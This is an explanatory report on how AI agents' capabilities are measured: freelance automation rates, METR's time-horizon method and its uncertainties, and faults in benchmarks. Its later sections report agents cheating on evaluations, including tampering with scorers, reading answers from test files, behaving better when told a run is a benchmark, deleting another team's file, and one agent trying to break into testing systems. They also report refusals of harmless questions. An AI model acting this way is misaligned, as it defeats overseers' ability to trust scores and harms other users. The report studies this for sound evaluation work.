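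When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Some agents had handed in corrupt files, or eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. The latest results, from July 2026, are much higher. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also reports what happened when an AI model judged some of the same work:

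| Agent | Rate by human judges | Rate by AI judge | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | Not reported | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Not reported | $150 |

Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) gives the top rate as 16.1%. That earlier figure, for Fable 5, covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

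The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% is only partly due to better models. The new agents also had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. The larger budgets probably helped too. Testing agents with these resources is still a fair way to find out what they can do.

The AI judge did badly because checking the work takes the same skills as doing it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the model in the right program to see this. The AI judge had passed older agents' work at the same rate as human judges, so a tester who trusted it on that basis would have overstated GPT-5.5's pass rate almost threefold.

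The Center for AI Safety also grouped the projects by how long they had taken a person, and found that agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones. Agents still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a professional, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

### Profit, acceptance and task success

An agent whose work clients accept might still lose money. If Fable 5 attempted all 240 projects and clients paid only for the 38 or so that passed, it would earn about $22,750, assuming those projects were of average value. That is $95 per attempt, so it would make a profit only if attempts cost less than that on average, and each was allowed to cost up to $150. The break-even point could well be lower, because agents may succeed mainly at low-value projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720, or 1.2% of the total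 value of all the projects.

If Fable 5 could tell in advance which 38 projects it would complete, it could decline the rest, spend at most $5,700 and keep about $17,000. An agent can therefore raise its profit by knowing which jobs to refuse, but this doesn't change its automation rate.

Mazeika and colleagues have a measure of their own that brings in cost, which they call autoflation. It is the share of the total bill that clients would save by using an agent wherever one does the job more cheaply:

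$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(H_i, A_i)}{\sum_i H_i}$$

Here $H_i$ is the freelancer's price for project $i$ and $A_i$ is the cost of the cheapest agent that completes it. If no agent does, the client pays $H_i$. The formula leaves out the money spent on failed attempts and the time spent checking them, so at low success rates it overstates the savings from using agents.

Agents score best when task success is measured item by item. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on work that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the marking scheme, though an employer who has to redo a third of the work may save little time. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title,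 met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Client acceptance is probably the best of the three measures for judging autonomy at present. The agent works alone from the brief to the finished files, and a bad location can't hurt the result as it can a shop's profit. But client acceptance covers only the middle of a freelancer's job, since somebody else has found the client and clarified the request. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores on such self-contained tasks wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession. Profit covers the whole job, but each AI-run shop has produced only one long run, people intervened, and there was no human shopkeeper for comparison.

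## Task length as a common measure: METR's time horizon

The share of workflows passed, the number of purchases completed and a shop's bank balance are all useful scores, but testers can't plot them on one chart. METR, the non-profit that developed RE-Bench, measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them, a unit that applies to many kinds of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. Testers who use this measure don't have to choose one milestone and argue over its wording, because any suitable task that someone has timed fits on the scale.

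An agent's two-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works before stopping. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks. The set it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each must be a single piece of work that people can't easily divide among themselves. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task, because each repair may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them.

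METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$ hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

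METR then tests the agents. It uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, and runs the agent six times on every task in a separate, larger set. Reviewers check any runs that look like cheating and correct the scores. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve that here falls from certain success on very short tasks to certain failure on very long ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten to twenty. One way to write it is

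$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the formula gives one half. Solving it for any other success rate $q$ gives the horizon at that rate:

$$h_q = h\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_{80\%} = h \times 0.25^{1/\beta}$$

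### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of each of four lengths, with these invented results:

| Human time | Tasks completed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94 |
| 1 hour | 80 |
| 4 hours | 50 |
| 16 hours | 20 |

The curve with $h = 4$ hours and $\beta = 1$ fits these numbers almost perfectly. The 50% horizon is four hours, but the 80% horizon is one hour, the 95% horizon is about 13 minutes, and the 99% horizon is less than two and a half minutes. The horizon shrinks this quickly because the success rate changes slowly with task length, so only much shorter tasks make the agent much more reliable. If the success rate fell more steeply, with $\beta = 4$, an agent with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 2 hours 50 minutes.

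Real agents are closer to the first case. METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success (quoted in tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8.

One possible explanation is that longer tasks give an agent more chances to slip, as in the 30-step example at the start. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a version of this idea, in which the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by another $h$:

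$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

For GPT-5 this would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, well above the 25 minutes from METR's curve, so accumulated slips don't fully explain the gap. Tasks of the same length also differ in how hard they are for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't help a user predict which two-hour jobs GPT-5 would do fairly reliably and which it would fail.

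The 50% mark has drawn much criticism. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls it arbitrary and objects that a graph of it doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and because these have followed a very similar trend, it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. That is a reasonable answer about how fast horizons grow, but the 80% horizons are still shorter. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is as wide for current models as it was for GPT-5, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon will take about nine months to reach today's 50% horizon.

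METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### From one hour to 27

METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. After METR added tasks in January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

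By spring the best models were close to the top of the scale, and METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) reported testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks without finding an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It still sometimes misunderstood detailed instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

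METR's new task set can measure longer time horizons. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, or one roughly every four months, which is fairly close to the reported rate even though the two horizons come from different task sets. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

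The 27-hour time horizon applies to tasks whose answers a program can check. The new set also has more open-ended tasks, on which models do worse. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain hard to establish.

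These weaknesses matter for OpenAI's 2028 goal because a 27-hour horizon on tasks with known answers is weak evidence that an agent can decide what is worth testing.

### The cost of long tasks

To place a 32-hour task on the scale properly, METR has to pay specialists to spend most of a working week on it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

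Measuring the horizon also takes more human work as agents improve. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. To keep the same number of tasks near the horizon, METR would soon need people to spend 320 hours on each task instead of 32. That is eight weeks of full-time work, during which the horizon would grow by about 40%.

METR has saved money by estimating how long some tasks take people instead of timing them. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 were eight hours or longer, but people had timed only five of those. Experts' guesses therefore largely determined the top of the scale, where the newest models are.

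### How precise the numbers are

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra now works at METR but doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). When an agent completes nearly all the short and medium tasks, the point where its success curve crosses 50% depends on a few long ones, so a handful of different results can move the estimate by many hours.

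Using more long tasks makes the time horizon estimate more precise. With METR's first task set, which had 14 tasks of at least eight hours, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. With 31 such tasks, it was 2.3 times the estimate.

Changing the tasks can also change a model's estimated horizon. With the January set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. Both shifts made progress look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers the larger set better overall.

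The human times add further uncertainty, because METR's averages leave out people who fail. Suppose one professional finishes a task in six hours and two others give up after ten. METR would record six hours, although a typical professional would need longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

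The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if METR recorded every task at half its true length, every model's horizon would also halve and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that varies with task length could distort the growth rate. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data and has asked METR for it.

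The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that task difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of this range, so some of the fast growth since 2023 probably reflects the scale rather than the models. This can't explain the growth since early 2025, when the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

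All this makes the horizon a better measure of progress than of what a particular agent can do. A model with a 27-hour horizon is clearly far ahead of one with a one-hour horizon, but a tester shouldn't conclude much from a difference between 20 hours and 27.

### New to the project

METR's task times come from professionals who have never seen the task before. A company's own programmer might fix a fault in half an hour after working on the program for years, while a contractor might need two hours, mostly to find the right file. METR would count this as a two-hour task. It acknowledges that its times probably overstate how long an expert needs in an ordinary job, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

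An agent with a 27-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do half of the jobs that take an experienced employee 27 hours. The jobs may have to be shorter, by an amount that depends on how much the employee's knowledge of the project helps, which will vary between workplaces.

But a newcomer is the right comparison for several milestones in earlier sections. A freelancer who takes a job from Upwork or a developer who builds a payment site from a page of specifications also starts with little more than the brief.

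### Clean tasks and usable work

METR rejects the idea that its chart shows AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people who share the chart often suggest this. METR argues that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job, because most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR's own tasks are much "cleaner" because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic checks. Training by reinforcement learning also works best on tasks of this kind.

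METR has some evidence of how much this matters. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Code can pass its tests and still be too badly organised for anyone else to maintain. Hong's results at Epoch AI, where no model met the standard for an employee, suggest a similar problem outside software engineering.

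Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside AI companies to estimate the gap. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, METR's method would give a horizon 33 times as long as the one on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. For the best models available on 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's central figure for OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes.

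The success rates in OpenAI's November study allow a rough check. In October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a $\beta$ of about 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's 12 minutes. At 50%, however, METR's horizon of 27 hours is only about 12 times as long as the 2.2 hours estimated here. Much of the difference at 80% arises because success falls slowly with length on OpenAI's tasks. The 16 minutes is also an extrapolation from tasks that take at least two hours.

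Naam's comparison has other weaknesses. Its METR figures are estimates based on a different index of AI capability, not measured horizons, and the OpenAI task lengths are also estimates. Naam also discusses the objection that researchers sometimes give an agent a task that nobody could do. If a fifth of the tasks at each length were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 80% of them.

Still, a gap of roughly ten times at the 50% mark is too large to ignore, and it is in the direction METR's own tests on messy work would suggest. Slower growth would be a bigger problem for METR's chart, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predict. But OpenAI's researchers were giving the agents harder work as the agents improved, so this comparison, unlike METR's, doesn't keep the tasks fixed.

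### Shopping and running a business

Evidence from other fields suggests that a time horizon measured on software tasks does not apply everywhere. Timing a person on an errand and looking up the result on the chart may therefore not predict when an agent could do it.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to benchmarks in other fields, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Much of the data was less reliable than METR's own. Horizons grew exponentially in these fields too, but their lengths differed. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so the same model might manage a day's work in one field and a minute's work in another.

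ClawBench suggests that shopping and booking were near the short end of the range of time horizons this spring. People took a median of less than four and a half minutes per task, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fewer than half, even excluding tasks where websites probably blocked it. Its 50% horizon on these tasks was therefore probably under five minutes, while METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for the closely related Opus 4.6. Even the low end of the Opus estimate, 5.3 hours, is more than 60 times as long.

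This comparison between two models is rough, but anyone who inferred from a 12-hour time horizon that an agent could complete a five-minute booking would have been wrong more often than right.

The method is not useful for some kinds of work. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones, so $\beta$ in METR's formula is close to zero and the curve is almost flat. A flat curve at a 16% success rate never crosses 50%, so the agent has no meaningful horizon on these projects. Its success depends more on the type of work than on its length.

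Running a shop raises a different problem, because it isn't clear how long the task is. Ordering tomorrow's bread takes a few minutes, and a year of such orders might count as 365 short tasks under METR's rule about work that can be split up. But a shopkeeper also has to remember which supplier failed to deliver in March and which products nobody bought, so the year is at least partly one long task. The café agent Mona handled many of the separate jobs but then lost track of its own orders, a failure that a test of separate jobs would miss.

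Human working time doesn't capture this difficulty well either. The one person who tried Vending-Bench spent five hours on it, so it might count as a five-hour task on METR's scale, even though the simulated business ran for months and the agents' failures often appeared late. A tester could instead record how many hours people work when they run a real shop for a year. With two shopkeepers for each of ten shops, each working 2,000 hours, this would take 40,000 hours, more than twelve times the total for the 50 software tasks.

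## When a pass does not show that the agent can do the task

METR's time horizons and most of the other scores in earlier sections come from counting passes. But an agent may pass because it cheated or got lucky, or because the test is faulty or its conditions are easier than those of ordinary use. Similar problems can make a capable agent fail.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched at the start of December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that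 another team was using.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so chance could explain the order of the models with the lowest rates, but not the gap between the best and worst models.

A model's cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. The judge in PostTrainBench raised 12 flags in 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. But METR found that the same model tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, another coding benchmark, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Testers therefore can't use a rate from Gray Swan's tracker to correct a score from another test.

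Knowing how many passes involved cheating helps in interpreting a benchmark score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured this for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that require the agent to find a hidden piece of text. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were invalid. Some agents found published solutions online, and others read the answer from the testing software's own files. An earlier review by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a well-known set of such tasks. NIST used old logs from other models and warned that its review might have missed cases, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

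### Detecting and preventing cheating

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a monitor model to read the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning and actions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all the models tested tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which made 67 attempts in 475 runs. These rates are minimums because the monitor can miss cases.

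When asked, the agents did not consistently admit to cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI's staff therefore also read the records of runs by hand before publishing any results, and to their knowledge no cheating has inflated a published score. Manual review seems to work, but it is slow, and reviewers can still miss unfamiliar ways of cheating.

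*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several methods of detecting cheating on programming tasks. It found that a judge model was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and that adding hidden tests barely improved detection. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one, without a judge. This makes the count of shortcuts taken more dependable, but only for the planted ones.

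Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis first added a simple rule against looking up solutions, then a longer list of forbidden actions with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the testing software, which may be harder to notice.

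Some apparent cheating is probably misunderstanding. In a small experiment for *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), OpenAI's Astra was asked to show "your ability" at chess, and it used a chess program available on the computer in all 20 games. When the instructions also defined ability as the agent's own reasoning, Astra didn't use the program in any of five games. Five games is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the change. Making the rule clearer is an easy fix, and it makes an accusation of cheating fairer. But even if Astra misunderstood the original instructions, winning with a chess program doesn't show that it can play chess well.

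An agent may also behave better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and chose an environment in which Fable 5.2 cheats unusually often. If the result holds more widely, a low cheating rate in an obvious test would be weak evidence that the agent rarely cheats in real work.

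### Faulty tasks and faulty grades

An honest agent can also pass without having the ability being tested. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes faults in the task from faults in the grade. A task is valid if the agents that can complete it are exactly those with the ability the test is meant to measure. It is faulty if, for example, an agent can find the correct flight in a leftover answer file. A grade is valid if the grader passes every completed task and no others, so accepting a flight on the wrong day is a grading fault.

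In τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, some airline customers ask for impossible things, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to leave the booking alone, so an agent could pass these tasks by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, although it had no ability to apply ticket rules.

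Other benchmarks had errors of very different sizes:

| Benchmark | Work tested | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | An agent can pass without doing the work | A score of 100% is possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Writing code for graphics processors | The test inputs miss errors | Scores 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | The grader compares text answers badly | Scores 5.2% too high |
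| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | The tests miss important cases | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places wrong |

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faulty tasks and seven had faulty grades, so at least four had both.

They propose the Agentic Benchmark Checklist as a remedy. Its recommendations include clearing old data before each task, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, writing an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible, and investigating odd results, such as an agent that fails the easy tasks but passes the hard ones. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Before publishing a score, any tester could also run a simple check with an agent that gives only empty replies.

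Later audits have kept finding faults, even in benchmarks that people had already checked, such as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found flawed tests in more than half of the tasks it sampled from that benchmark. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24. Leaving those out raised the agents' accuracy and made their confidence look more justified, since an agent that is sure of a correct answer seems overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

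Even simple questions often have faults. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a Google benchmark of questions that most people find easy. Its designers audited 251 groups of questions that people could solve and threw out 115 (46%) for problems such as ambiguous wording and wrong answers.

A faulty task can also lead an agent to cheat. AISI once set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The agent kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

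### Once in five tries, or all five

Even on a sound test, an honest agent that usually passes may not pass every time. If it has an 80% chance of passing each task on any one try, then in five independent tries it has a 99.97% chance of passing a given task at least once ($1 - 0.2^5$) but only a 33% chance of passing it all five times ($0.8^5$). Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where $k$ is the number of tries.

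But agents rarely have the same chance on every task. If $p_i$ is the agent's chance of success on task $i$, and there are $T$ tasks, the two measures are

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^k$$

The results below are for three imaginary agents that each attempt 100 tasks. All three succeed in 80% of single attempts.

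| How the successes are spread | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance on every task | 99.97% | 33% |
| 60 tasks always solved, 30 solved two times in three, 10 never | 90% | 64% |
| 80 tasks always solved, 20 never | 80% | 80% |

Repeating the test doesn't change the result for the agent in the last row. An agent that averages 80% can therefore pass anywhere from 33% to 80% of tasks five times out of five, and a tester can find out the share only by repeating each task.

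Which agent is more useful depends on whether its user can easily check the work. A programmer with good automatic tests might prefer the first agent, because running it again will nearly always produce a solution. Someone using an agent to buy plane tickets would prefer the last agent, provided they know which 20 tasks not to give it.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Humanity's First Exam measures consistency in this way. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with different details. One family, for example, asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam. Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times, without tools. A model's family score is its estimated chance of getting 16 out of 16 answers right when it tries each of the four questions four times.

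They estimate the chance for each question from the number of correct answers, $c$, among the six:

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A model that gets all six answers right scores 1, but one mistake lowers the score to $5/15$, or one third. The family score is the product of the scores for the four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers it by two thirds.

| Model | Right on a single try | Same question right four times | Whole family right, 16 out of 16 |
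|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models average 86% in the last column. Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on a single try, but by 29 points when every answer has to be right.

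GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes evidently cluster on a few questions. If each of its answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would have completed only about 70% of families ($0.978^{16}$), but it completed 92.4%. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and they set a demanding standard of 16 correct answers in a row, so the 86% doesn't mean that models get one in seven ordinary easy questions wrong. People were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 original questions used to build the families, even after the designers had dropped those that fewer than three in four people solved. Nobody asked the same people again, so there is no human figure comparable to the 86%.

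More reasoning time helped most models, but not on all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 63.1% at its low setting to 80.5% at its high setting. It gained 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only three on questions about pictures. The small gain on pictures matters because visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers, and agents that use a browser or a desktop often work from screenshots.

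### Agents that do the same job five times

Each question in Humanity's First Exam takes one reply, whereas Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested agents with tools. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in τ-bench and in GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant. They measured whether an agent behaved the same way each time, coped with changed conditions, could identify when it was likely to be wrong, and avoided serious harm when it failed.

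They measure how consistent outcomes are by averaging $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 on a task if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. All models scored low. Overall reliability, which combines this measure with others, improved only slightly over 24 months of new releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

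This seems to conflict with Humanity's First Exam, where Claude Fable 5.2 has a family score of 73.7% and Fable 5.1 only 49.7%. Part of the explanation is that the Princeton measure is designed not to depend on how often an agent succeeds. An agent that goes from always failing a task to succeeding four times out of five has become more useful, but its consistency score for that task drops from 1 to 0.36. For a milestone, the share of tasks an agent completes in every run is more relevant. The Princeton results also stop at models from mid-2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

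Turning off the randomness in a model's choice of words does not guarantee consistent results. Rabanser and colleagues did this wherever the developer allowed it, but outcomes still varied, possibly because tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change what the model writes. Choosing a larger model did not reliably help either, since smaller ones were often at least as consistent. The team suspects that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

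### Worse conditions, other scaffolds and bigger budgets

Most benchmarks run on stable copies of websites with fast connections. WAREX, a 2025 project, adds network failures and website faults, such as unexpected pop-ups, to existing web benchmarks, including WebArena. Agents completed considerably fewer tasks under these conditions. Scores from the original benchmarks therefore probably overstate how well an agent will do with a poor connection or a badly maintained website.

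Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton got more encouraging results. When they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, by returning errors or timing out, most models did nearly as well as before. The results may differ because an agent that gets an error message can tell that it should try again, but it may mistake a half-loaded page for a complete one. Newer models may also be better at recovering.

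Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Some models did noticeably worse when a request had the same meaning in different words, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Recent models handled rewording modestly better. A tester can expose this weakness with little effort by writing each task in several ways, as the Princeton team did with five versions.

Scaffold and budget can change a score more than any of these faults can. GPT-5.4's score on the corrected CORE-Bench rose from 51% to 95% when Nadgir and colleagues changed the scaffold. In Humanity's First Exam, turning off Gemini 3.6 Flash's reasoning lowered its family score from 44.7% to 8.0%. Publishing the scaffold and budget makes scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't show what the agent could do with a better set-up. Testers can try several scaffolds and keep the best, although choosing by their scores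 on the test tasks would favour scaffolds that scored well by chance. METR avoids this by using separate practice tasks to choose.

### When a failure hides an ability

In ClawBench, refusals, blocked websites and a poor scaffold may all have lowered GPT-5.4's score, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish these causes from inability. Kelly and colleagues separated refusals from wrong answers. Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs, although the questions were harmless, and these refusals lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. They count refusals as failures, which is reasonable for anyone choosing a model. When they instead counted every refusal, cut-off answer and technical error as correct, only three pairs of neighbours in the ranking of 18 models changed places, so refusals don't explain why some models did so much worse than others.

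Where refusals are common, the tester may need the developer's help. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured the two models' hacking ability with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. This is the right way to find out what the models can do, but AISI points out that the results don't apply to the public versions. A forecast about "what AI can do" and one about "what a customer can get an AI to do" could therefore have different outcomes on the same day. Few independent testers can get a model without its safeguards, so most can check only the second forecast.

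Problems with graders and test environments can also make agents fail tasks they are able to do. Zhu and colleagues cite one analysis in which unstated assumptions about the format of answers lowered scores by 5.3%. In another, WebArena's copied websites limited how often agents could make requests, so the agents couldn't finish some tasks. The checklist recommends stating the required format in the instructions and stopping the test if a service fails.

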